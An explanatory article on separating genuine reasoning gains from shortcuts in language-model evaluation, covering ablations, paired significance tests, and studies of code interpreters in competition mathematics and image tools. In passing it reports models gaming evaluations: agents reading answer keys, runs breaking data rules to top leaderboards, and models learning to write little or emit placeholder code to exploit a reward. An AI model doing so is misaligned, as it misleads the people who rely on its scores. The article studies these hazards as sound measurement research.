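# Distinguishing genuine reasoning improvement from shortcut changes in language model evaluation

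## What a higher score can and cannot show

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking the answers. The usual score is final-answer accuracy, the share of problems for which the model's last answer is correct, however the model reached it. This score often rises when researchers give the model a calculator, a search engine, a longer prompt or a different computer to work on. The model may now be able to work out more answers, or it may only have a new way to reach answers without working them out. To tell these apart, researchers change one thing at a time and compare the results on individual problems as well as the total score.

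### How researchers test a model

In the simplest test, a model answers a question and a program marks the reply by comparing it with a stored answer. Many current models first write a chain of thought, which is the text they produce while working towards an answer. A model's context is everything it can read while it writes: the question, the instructions, and any documents or worked examples the researchers add.

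A tool is a program the model can call by writing a request in a set format. A Python interpreter, for instance, runs code the model has written and returns the output as text. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls tools and reads the results until it stops on its own. Its environment is whatever the tools can reach, such as a folder of files, a web browser or a simulated shop.

The harness is the software that gives a model its task, tools and environment and scores the result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs the tests and scores them. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome. An agent may write at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's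 database holds a reservation.

A score measures a model and its harness together. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on 169 software-repair tasks in which complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 when the model stayed the same and only the harness's handling of context changed.

### Four reasons for a higher score

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 mathematics problems unaided, and 60 when it can also run Python code. The improvement may come from derivation, which means working out the answer from the problem. For example, the model might use code to test an idea on small cases, notice a mistake, and find an argument it would otherwise have missed.

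The model may instead have the same ideas as before and delegate the computation to a tool. For example, it may hand over arithmetic that it used to get wrong, or write a loop that checks every candidate up to a million. This can improve accuracy substantially. On *BeyondBench*, a reasoning benchmark designed to resist contamination, removing tools lowered overall accuracy by 16.81% for GPT-5, 15.86% for GPT-5-mini and 43.95% for GPT-5-nano. The smallest model lost the most, which is consistent with the tool doing calculations the model could not do reliably, though overall accuracy alone cannot confirm this. Researchers disagree about whether a model that works this way is reasoning.

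The model may also have found or recalled the ten extra answers. If the answer key is in the folder that the interpreter can read, the model can open it. Doing so is a shortcut, a way to reach a passing answer without the work the test was meant to measure. It is also an example of runtime contamination, which means that the answer is reachable while the test runs, whereas contamination usually means that test questions or answers were in the training data. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) points out that a model can get the same score on a medical exam question by reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the printed choices, or remembering the question from training.

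What counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test, and test designers do not always foresee good solutions. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking problem in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test scored this as a failure, although the customer got a better result than the designers had planned for.

Finally, the score may rise with effort, meaning how much reasoning a model needs or spends before it can give its answer. Many models have a setting for this. In a simulated shop that steers buyers away from the best purchase, *CAVEAT* (2026) records GPT-5.6-Sol choosing the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low effort and 90.0% at high effort, with the model and the shop unchanged. A comparison that adds a tool and also lets the model think for longer cannot credit the tool with the whole gain. (Effort itself has several competing measures.)

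One response is process-level evaluation, which grades the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues for it because memorisation and comprehension can also produce correct answers. Reading thousands of solutions takes people a long time, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. The judge's errors then become part of the measurement. The other response is ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and compares results with everything else held fixed.

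### Early history: questions with a part missing

Ablating the question, or removing part of it, is the older practice. In 2018 several groups applied it to natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, if a caption says that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock, it follows that at least three people are on the dock, but not that the woman sells sticks to provide for a family.

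Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that never saw the first sentence of each pair. Without that sentence, the classifier should do little better than guessing. On the best-known dataset, SNLI, always choosing the most common label gave 34.3% accuracy, while the classifier reached 69.0%. It beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets tested, and on one of the six it also beat the best published system that read both sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traces the effect to the paid workers who wrote the second sentences, whose word choices differed by label. A classifier that used only words and pairs of words could detect these patterns.

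These experiments showed that the datasets contained a shortcut, but not that a system given both sentences was using it. The difference between a shortcut that is available and one that a model relies on has remained an issue in this field ever since.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. For example, an image classifier recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach because it has learned to detect grass. Another classifier appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. Animals use shortcuts too. Rats once seemed to find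 their way through a maze by telling apart subtle colours, but the ability vanished when the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. Geirhos and colleagues adopted a rule from comparative psychology that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability when shortcut learning explains the result well enough. Their shortcuts are regularities that a network learns in training. The wider definition used here also covers actions during the test, such as an agent opening an answer file.

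Recent models still score above chance when part of a test item is removed. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that they do so when given only the answer choices, and that much longer reasoning does not raise this score significantly.

### Replacing the right answer

Evaluators can also remove the familiar link between a multiple-choice question and its answer while keeping the question's format. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct option. A model that merely associates a question with a remembered answer no longer finds that answer among the options, so it has to reject every other option.

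They ran 16 models on the public benchmark MMLU, with 13,346 usable questions, and on a private set of 950 usable questions at Spanish university entrance level. Each set had an English and a Spanish version. Every model's accuracy fell, by between 10% and 93% of its original value. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025), the preprint of the same study, gives the scores for each model. On MMLU in English, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.65, DeepSeek-R1-70B from 0.72 to 0.60, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.86 to 0.40, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind DeepSeek-R1-70B. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't show how current models would perform.

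Lost recall probably explains only part of the fall. GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped from 0.66 to 0.09 on questions with four options, where blind guessing gives 0.25. A model that had only lost the ability to recall answers would guess. To score far below that, it must avoid the new correct option, "none of the others", which the researchers note is usually a wrong answer in real exams. Rejecting three options is also harder than recognising one, and the study had no human test-takers to show how much harder the altered questions are for people. The average loss was 57% on the public set and 50% on the private one, which is consistent with some effect of prior exposure, but the two sets also differ in subjects and difficulty.

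Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with more carefully checked questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They altered 100 medical exam questions, had a clinician check each one, and kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. Automatic substitution without this check would have kept the other 32, where a sound answer could be marked wrong. They also told the models to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Scores therefore still fell on the checked questions, but much less for the two models trained for reasoning.

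Newer models score much lower when the answer options are removed. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests of fourteen models, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without. Here too, the task changed along with the shortcut, because composing an answer is harder than picking one, and a model judge had to decide which free-text answers were right. Another remedy is to keep the options but show them later. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models on 15 benchmarks, finds that multiple choice remained a good guide to performance as long as the models reasoned before seeing the options.

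### Comparing the same problems

The model that scored 50 without Python and 60 with it took the same 100 problems both times, which allows a paired comparison where each problem serves as its own control. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both take the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence of a difference between the students.

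Suppose the model gained 15 problems with the tool and lost 5. The full count is then:

| | Solved with tool | Not solved with tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved without tool** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Not solved without tool** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The problems that a model gets right under one condition are its solved set. The two solved sets here share 45 problems. The 80 problems with the same result in both conditions carry no information about which condition is better, so the test uses only the 20 that changed. If the tool made no difference, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a fair coin. Twenty coins can fall in 1,048,576 ways, and 21,700 of them show 15 or more heads. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives

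p = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.041.

A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would turn up about four times in a hundred if the tool did nothing. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test (1947). An approximate form is also used, and the two can fall on opposite sides of the customary 0.05 threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which two models differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and the p-value is 0.049 with the approximation and 0.054 with the exact test.

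The same ten-point gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many problems the model newly solves and how many it stops solving. A paired test gives p = 0.002 if the model gains 10 problems and loses none, but p = 0.20 if it gains 30 and loses 20. An unpaired test, which treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of problems, gives about 0.15 in both cases. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report gives only the two total scores.

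Some answers change when the same test is repeated under identical conditions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable, because the hardware and software that run the model introduce small differences.

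A steady total score can hide many changes in individual results. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items on the first run and 8 on the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent whose overall quality score barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed in every run, one failed in every run, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

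A comparison needs a repeat-run control, a second run of the same condition, to show how much results vary by chance. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems without a tool and 60 with it, gaining 15 and losing 5. If it repeats the run without the tool and scores 50 again, but gains 6 problems and loses 6, then the 5 losses with the tool are no evidence that the tool does harm. The 15 gains are well above 6, but some would probably have appeared in a repeat run too, so nobody can list 15 problems that the tool made solvable. Averaging several runs per condition on each problem makes much smaller differences detectable. For a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a typical unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

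### Shortcut use and shortcut dependence

Even a well-controlled gain does not show how the model reached its answers. Fifteen answers copied from a key raise the score by the same 0.041 as fifteen derived answers. Researchers can measure two quantities to find out how much of a score depends on a shortcut. Shortcut use is the share of runs in which the model is seen to take a shortcut. Shortcut dependence is the share of successes that disappear when the shortcut is removed.

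Shortcut use, the share of runs in which a model opens an answer key, can differ widely from shortcut dependence, the share of its solved problems that it fails once the key is removed. Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems once, with an answer key in an accessible folder. Model A opens the key in 40 runs and solves 60 problems. When researchers delete the key, it still solves 57 of those 60, because it mostly used the key to check answers it had already worked out. Its shortcut use is 40%, and its dependence is 3 out of 60, or 5%. Model B opens the key in only 10 runs, each time on a problem it cannot solve alone, and solves 20 problems. Without the key, it solves 10 of those 20, so its use is 10% and its dependence is 50%. Counting only file openings would wrongly suggest that Model A's score depends more on the key.

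Both measures can be inaccurate. Use includes only what someone detects in the trajectory, so it can miss a remembered answer, which requires no tool call. Dependence needs the repeat-run control because some successes disappear on a second run even when nothing has been removed. In the example above, 6 of 50 (12%) disappeared this way, which is more than Model A's entire 5%. Removal can also block legitimate resources. Cutting off the internet blocks both the answer key and the software manual, so the fall in score overstates dependence on the answer key.

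Nananukul and Kejriwal report a real case in which a shortcut seems to be available but does not explain the score. They showed models only the answer choices of medical questions and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, which suggests that they had seen those questions before. If their exam scores depended on memory, accuracy should have been lower on the questions they could not reconstruct, but it was not. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the shortcut, because the researchers only sorted the questions by whether models could reconstruct them. A model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive choices, or fail to reconstruct one that it has seen.

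How much a rarely used shortcut matters also depends on whether one looks at the best score or at averages. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran coding agents 312 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each resulting program on flights the agents never saw, measuring the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Ten runs broke the rules about which data the program could learn from, and these included the seven highest scores. Excluding the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the spread between the average scores of the different agent and model combinations.

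## A code interpreter in competition mathematics

A model that can run Python can often answer a mathematics problem by trying cases, without deriving the answer. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025; published at ACL 2026) tested how access to a code interpreter changes the solutions that models write. With the interpreter, seven models gave more correct answers on average, but their written solutions left out slightly more of the reasoning. The researchers call this tool-induced myopia, meaning that the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

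### A correct answer without a proof

One problem in the study is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that splits into three pairs so that two of the pairs' products add up to the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash found one such set by algebra, the numbers from 6 to 11, where 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote a script to look for others, which found 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. These three sets are the right answer, but a script can try only finitely many starting numbers, so a proof must also show that no set of larger numbers works.

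A short argument supplies it. Let n be the smallest of the six numbers. No pair has a product larger than (n + 4)(n + 5), or n² + 9n + 20. The sum of the other two products is smallest when n is paired with n + 3, and n + 1 with n + 2, which gives 2n² + 6n + 2. A solution therefore requires

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20,

or (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n is at most 6. Only six starting numbers remain, and a script that checks all six completes the proof.

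Fatahi Bayat and colleagues accept the use of code for an exact calculation, such as a determinant, if the solution also contains the derivation. They count a solution as myopic when it uses a search in place of a proof, or a pattern in a few cases in place of a general argument. In another of their examples, Claude Opus 4 had to find a formula that holds for sets of any size n. It wrote code for small sets, the results for n = 2, 3 and 4 matched 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n, and it then checked the pattern further.

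Such a search is enough for a user who only needs the answer, so it is a shortcut only in a test of mathematical argument.

### Problems where Python helps but is not enough

The researchers wanted problems that would encourage a model to compute but still require an argument. They began with 3,472 problems from four collections of competition mathematics. To limit contamination, they took only the 2024 and 2025 exams from AIME, an American competition. From Omni-MATH, which rates the difficulty of its problems from 1 to 10, they took only those rated 5 or higher.

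The researchers then used GPT-5 to classify each problem by whether Python would help and whether Python alone would be enough to solve it. They kept the 1,679 problems where Python was classified as helpful but not enough, and named the set PyMath. Of these, 1,448 (86%) came from Omni-MATH. They tested models on 1,000 problems and kept the other 679 for training. The selection depends on GPT-5's estimate of what code could do, and the researchers acknowledge that it is imperfect. If the set includes a problem that code alone can solve, a model that solves it with code has not skipped any reasoning the problem requires.

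The experiment covered GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, each with and without its developer's code interpreter. The models chose when to run code, so the results compare having an interpreter with not having one. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%, but GPT-4.1 did so on only 25.9%, GPT-4.1-mini on 16.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 14.3%.

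An available tool can change a model's behaviour even when the model never calls it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a study of models that can zoom into images, separates this effect from the effect of calling the tool. It counts the problems a model newly solves and those it newly fails, then splits each count by whether the model called the tool. PyMath's averages combine all four groups.

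### Four ways to grade a solution

The first measure is final-answer accuracy, as judged by GPT-5. This measure cannot distinguish the script from the proof in the six-integer problem. The other three measures are forms of process-level evaluation. The researchers applied them only to solutions with a correct final answer, so that they could compare how a model reasons separately from how often it succeeds.

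A model's **win rate** with the code interpreter is the share of comparisons in which its solution with the tool beats its solution to the same problem without it. GPT-5 gives each solution an error score from 0 to 5 in four categories: logic, unsupported assumptions, creativity (a wrong or unoriginal strategy), and algebra or arithmetic. The solution with the lower average score wins. If the averages are equal, the clearer solution wins.

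Both solutions come from the same model, so a judge's preference for one model's style should matter less than usual. The scoring rules are a bigger concern. They treat an unoriginal strategy as an error, so a valid search through every case could lose marks. Wins are also not weighted by size, so a solution with one fewer trivial flaw counts as much as one that avoids a fatal gap.

Later studies give mixed evidence on how well models grade mathematical arguments. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions to six olympiad problems and compared models' marks with experts' marks on 48 solutions. Their main measure of agreement is 1 for identical marks and 0 for agreement no better than chance, with larger disagreements penalized more heavily. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with a reference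 solution and a marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them. The PyMath judge also compared solutions without a reference, although choosing the better of two may be easier than giving a mark out of seven.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports better results on a simpler task, deciding whether a proof passes when the judge has a reference solution. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human graders on 85.5% of 200 proofs, and the far cheaper GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 87.5%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. Grayzel also tried passing a proof only when three cheap judges all passed it, but human graders had failed about one in seven of those proofs.

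A judge's errors may also favour one side. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of a student's solution 86.7% of the time, while a model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time. The model often marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to omit. If GPT-5 does the same, it would favour solutions that show more steps, such as those from a model without an interpreter, which has to write out its calculations.

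**Miss rate.** GPT-5 divides the reference solution into its smallest logical steps and checks which of them appear in the model's solution, in the same or equivalent form. The miss rate is

missing reference steps / all reference steps.

If a reference solution has ten steps and the model's solution contains six of them, the miss rate is 40%. A model that proves the result by a different valid route can miss nearly all of them, as the researchers acknowledge. Even without the interpreter, the seven models missed 46.2% of the reference steps on average in solutions with correct answers, so the tool can't have caused those misses. Some steps are probably missing because the model took a different route, some because they were too obvious to write down, and some because the reasoning has real gaps. Comparing the same model with and without the tool removes part of this problem, but the tool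 may also lead the model to a different valid method.

**Process reward model accuracy.** Developers train a process reward model to score each step of a solution, usually so that they can use the scores to train or guide another model. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues combined the step scores from one such model into one score per solution. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained that model, in *ProcessBench*, on about 800,000 solution steps that people had labelled as right or wrong.

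Zheng and colleagues also tested how well such graders work. Experts marked the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions, or confirmed that there was none. Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which a grader finds the first error, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes. The grader's score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A grader that passes everything has a = 0, so it scores 0. On a scale of 100, the grader later used for PyMath scored 68.2 on primary-school problems but only 44.3 on Omni-MATH, the source of most PyMath problems. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model that Zheng and colleagues simply asked to find the first error, scored 82.4 on Omni-MATH.

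This grader is also poor at comparing models. On PyMath it scored GPT-4.1-mini's unaided solutions at 93.0 and GPT-5's at 57.5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems and missed fewer reference steps. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute such results to the known tendency of these graders to treat fluency as a sign of correctness and to be unreliable on long solutions in which a model corrects itself. They add that a grader of single steps may miss the replacement of a derivation with code output, since the remaining steps can all look sound.

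Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found related faults in two other process reward models. Both were robust to changes in wording. But one, a close relative of the PyMath grader, mostly kept its scores high when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question. When they trained a small model to maximise this grader's score, it learned to avoid errors by writing very little.

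### Results by model

All figures are percentages. In each pair, the first is without the interpreter and the second with it.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate | Process reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 58.6 / 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 54.4 / 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 49.0 / 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
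| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 56.0 / 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 52.7 / 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 54.6 / 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 52.4 / 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

(The paper gives the unaided averages as 37.6 for accuracy and 45.9 for miss rate, but its own rows average to 37.8 and 46.2.)

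The most consistent sign of a change is the miss rate, which rose for all seven models. The average rise was small, at 2.6 points, or about one more missing step for every 38 in the reference solutions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues expected tool-induced myopia to produce steady or better accuracy but worse results on all three other measures. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this pattern, and so does GPT-4.1-mini if a 1.3-point loss of accuracy counts as steady.

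Most of the accuracy gain came from two models whose unaided solutions the judge, GPT-5, did not prefer. o4-mini gained 19.3 points and Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5, while the other five models gained 1.3 on average. GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with the interpreter by 58.6 to 41.3 for Claude Opus 4 and by 50.9 to 49.0 for o4-mini. However, Claude Opus 4's score from the process reward model fell by 20.1 points, the largest fall of any model. The two process measures therefore gave opposite results for Claude Opus 4, which used the interpreter most.

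The paper's abstract says that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often". This figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini alone. Its unaided solutions won 58.6% of comparisons and its tool-assisted ones won 41.4%, a ratio of 1.415 but a difference of 17.2 percentage points. *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a blog post from Megagon Labs, where the researchers work, says that models without tools outperform the others "by up to 41.5%", which a reader could easily take for a gap of 41.5 points. GPT-4.1-mini ran code on only about one problem in six, so many of the solutions behind this figure may contain no code.

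Some of the differences could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 solved only 246 of the 1,000 problems without the tool, so if both answers in a comparison had to be correct, it provided at most 246 comparisons. Even with all 246, a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 54.4 to 45.6 about 18% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's result is harder to attribute to chance, because even with its maximum of 287 comparisons, a fair coin would give a split as uneven as GPT-4.1-mini's less than 1% of the time.

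### Do more tool calls make solutions worse?

The researchers grouped solutions by number of tool calls: 0 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. For most models, the unaided solution won more often as the number of calls rose. The miss rate generally increased, and the process reward model's scores fell. The trend sometimes reversed in the last group, which contained few solutions.

Harder problems could produce the same trend. A model that is stuck tends to run more code, and a hard problem usually has a long solution with more steps to miss. This objection applies less to the win rate, which compares two solutions to the same problem. But the win rate still has a selection effect, because the comparison includes an unaided solution only if its answer is correct. On a hard problem, a model without a computer has few ways to get the correct answer other than a good derivation.

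Fatahi Bayat and colleagues checked whether complicated code was responsible. They compared the miss rate with the length of the code and with its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. Correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.26, and none was significant at the 0.05 level. This makes complicated code an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out problem difficulty, because a hard problem can have simple code. Comparing problems of equal difficulty would be a better check, and Omni-MATH's ratings would allow this for most of PyMath. Testing the same problems with different limits on the number of calls would be better still.

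Counting calls also fails to distinguish between different uses of the tool. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-235B-Thinking used Python to check reasoning it had already done. A solution with eight such checks would fall in the same group as one that ran eight searches for the answer.

### Different errors and a manual check

For a more direct comparison, the researchers took only problems that a model solved both with and without the interpreter, and asked GPT-5 which kinds of error each solution contained. With the interpreter, logic errors were more common in all seven models, by between 0.1 and 6.1 percentage points, and unsupported assumptions were more common in six. Algebra and arithmetic errors were less common in four models, as expected if code did the calculations, but more common in three.

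The paper describes this as a shift from arithmetic mistakes to failures of logic, assumption and creativity. The evidence for creativity is weak, since those errors increased in four models and decreased in three, including a fall of 9.0 points for Claude Opus 4. The rise in logic errors is better evidence of a real change in the solutions than the overall miss rate, because both sides of the comparison use the same problems, though it still depends on GPT-5's judgement.

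People also read some of the tool-assisted solutions. For each model, the researchers took the ten with the highest miss rates among those that had a correct answer, lost to the unaided version, and in which the process reward model had flagged an error. Of these 70 solutions, 38 (54.3%) showed tool-induced myopia. Solutions from some weaker models contained telltale phrases such as "one numerically finds", while GPT-5's used code results in place of missing derivations without comment.

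The sample contains only the solutions that looked worst, so the 54.3% does not estimate how common the problem is. The researchers take it as evidence that their automated measures track myopia. To show that, they would also need to read solutions that scored well on those measures and find less myopia in them. A sample of unaided solutions would help too, because flawed reasoning behind a correct answer is common without any tool. Zheng and colleagues' experts found a wrong step in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers that they checked.

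The readers found myopia more often in Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, the two models whose tool-assisted solutions GPT-5 preferred overall, than in the Gemini models. Evidently, a model's solutions can improve on most problems even if it replaces proofs with searches on some.

### Which problems are in the comparison

Grading only correct answers also makes o4-mini's two miss rates hard to compare. The model solved 644 of 1,000 problems with the interpreter and 451 without it. If each rate covers every problem solved in that condition, the rate with the interpreter includes at least 193 problems that the other does not, and these are probably harder.

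Suppose that o4-mini kept all 451 of its original problems and wrote equally complete solutions to them, with the same miss rate of 45.5%. Its overall miss rate would still rise to the reported 47.6% if its miss rate on the 193 new problems were m, where

(451 × 45.5 + 193 × m) / 644 = 47.6, so m ≈ 52.5.

A rate of 52.5% on harder problems is quite plausible. o4-mini's whole increase could therefore come from a change in which problems it solved, with no change in how it solved the old ones.

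The same explanation fails for GPT-5. With the tool, it solved 719 problems instead of 675, and its miss rate rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. To explain that rise, the 44 extra problems would need a miss rate of about 120%, which is impossible. GPT-5's solutions to the problems it had solved unaided must therefore have changed, unless it failed to solve many of those problems with the tool. GPT-4.1-mini's miss rate rose by 4.2 points although it solved fewer problems with the tool, so extra problems cannot explain that increase either.

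Restricting the comparison to problems solved both ways, as the researchers did for error types, removes this difficulty but leaves out the newly solved problems, which are the source of the accuracy gain. o4-mini's newly solved problems number at least 193, and they have no correct unaided solutions to compare with. Someone would have to grade the new solutions on their own merits to learn whether the model derived the answers or searched for them. PyMath's evidence of weaker reasoning therefore does not show how o4-mini gained most of its 19.3 points, and other experiments suggest that running code can extend what models can solve. Comparing the set of problems solved with code to the set solved without it, as some studies of image tools do, would at least identify which problems to examine.

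### Two attempts to fix it

The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. First, they inserted one sentence after the problem, as if the model had written it, with the instruction to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The second remedy was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make it more likely to produce the preferred one.

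The preferred example in each pair was a solution that GPT-4.1 had written with the extra sentence. For the other example, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite passages of that solution to rely on the code's output and skip some of the mathematics. The code and the final answer stayed the same, and both versions had to be correct, so training rewarded the fuller explanation rather than a better answer.

| GPT-4.1 | Final-answer accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate | Process reward model accuracy |
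|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 88.6 |
| Interpreter | 27.0 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 85.9 |
| Interpreter and extra sentence | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| Interpreter and preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

With the extra sentence, the win rate rose by 7.1 points, but accuracy fell by 1.9 points, which cancelled most of the interpreter's 2.4-point benefit. This suggests a trade-off between finding answers and explaining them, at least when the only change is an instruction. It also suggests that GPT-4.1 could still write better arguments with the interpreter, since it did so when told to.

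Preference training avoided the trade-off on these figures. It gave the best win rate and miss rate of the four conditions, and accuracy was 0.6 points higher than with the interpreter alone. Identical runs of coding agents can differ by more than that, so the safer conclusion is that accuracy did not fall. The process reward model rated solutions lower after both remedies, either because their steps were less correct or because this unreliable grader made another error.

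The training result could also mean that GPT-4.1 learned to write fuller explanations while finding its answers the same way as before. The rejected examples contained phrases such as "the computation suggests", and the preferred ones spelled out more steps. All three process measures assess the written solution, and a model can find an answer by search and then write a derivation for it. Testing the trained model without the interpreter would be informative, because its accuracy should rise above 24.6% if it had learned to derive more.

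### Newer models

The seven models in the PyMath study date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning may be smaller in stronger models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that this gap shrinks for the best and largest models, whereas earlier work found that it widened with size. That study tested formal-style proofs, so it does not show whether the extra gap that appears when models use an interpreter also shrinks.

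*DecoyCount* (2026) tests GPT-6 with and without a code interpreter on a different task, counting objects in images that contain a trap. A cue identifying the trap raised accuracy from 27.31% to 46.65% without the interpreter and from 35.72% to 57.65% with it. The interpreter improved accuracy both with and without the cue, but the cue's benefit was 2.59 points larger with the interpreter, so GPT-6 had not become less dependent on being told about the trap.

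The researchers warn against concluding that the tool harmed GPT-6's reasoning, because the interpreter also made the model's runs longer and changed their structure, which may have helped the model benefit more from the cue. In a more controlled comparison, they kept the agent and its interpreter fixed and added SAM3, a tool that picks out objects in an image. Accuracy without the cue rose by 3.61 points, and the benefit of the cue shrank by 4.52 points.

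## Image tools in multimodal agents

Some multimodal models, which read images as well as text, can also write code to crop, enlarge, rotate or measure an image, run the code, and look at the result before answering. This should help when a detail is too small to make out at first. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools let two agents solve problems they could not solve otherwise. In one of their examples, an agent has to say what a glove in a street-food photograph is made of. It writes Python code that only displays the original photograph again, and then answers. A model without tools answers correctly on the first try.

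### Two agents and five conditions

The agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, are small open models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Thyme to decide whether a question needs code, using 100,000 examples that needed no code. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built DeepEyesV2 by first training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on worked examples of tool use. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, properly formatted answers.

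An earlier attempt used reinforcement learning without the worked examples and added a bonus for writing code. That model wrote exactly one block of code per question, and the block usually contained only placeholder comments.

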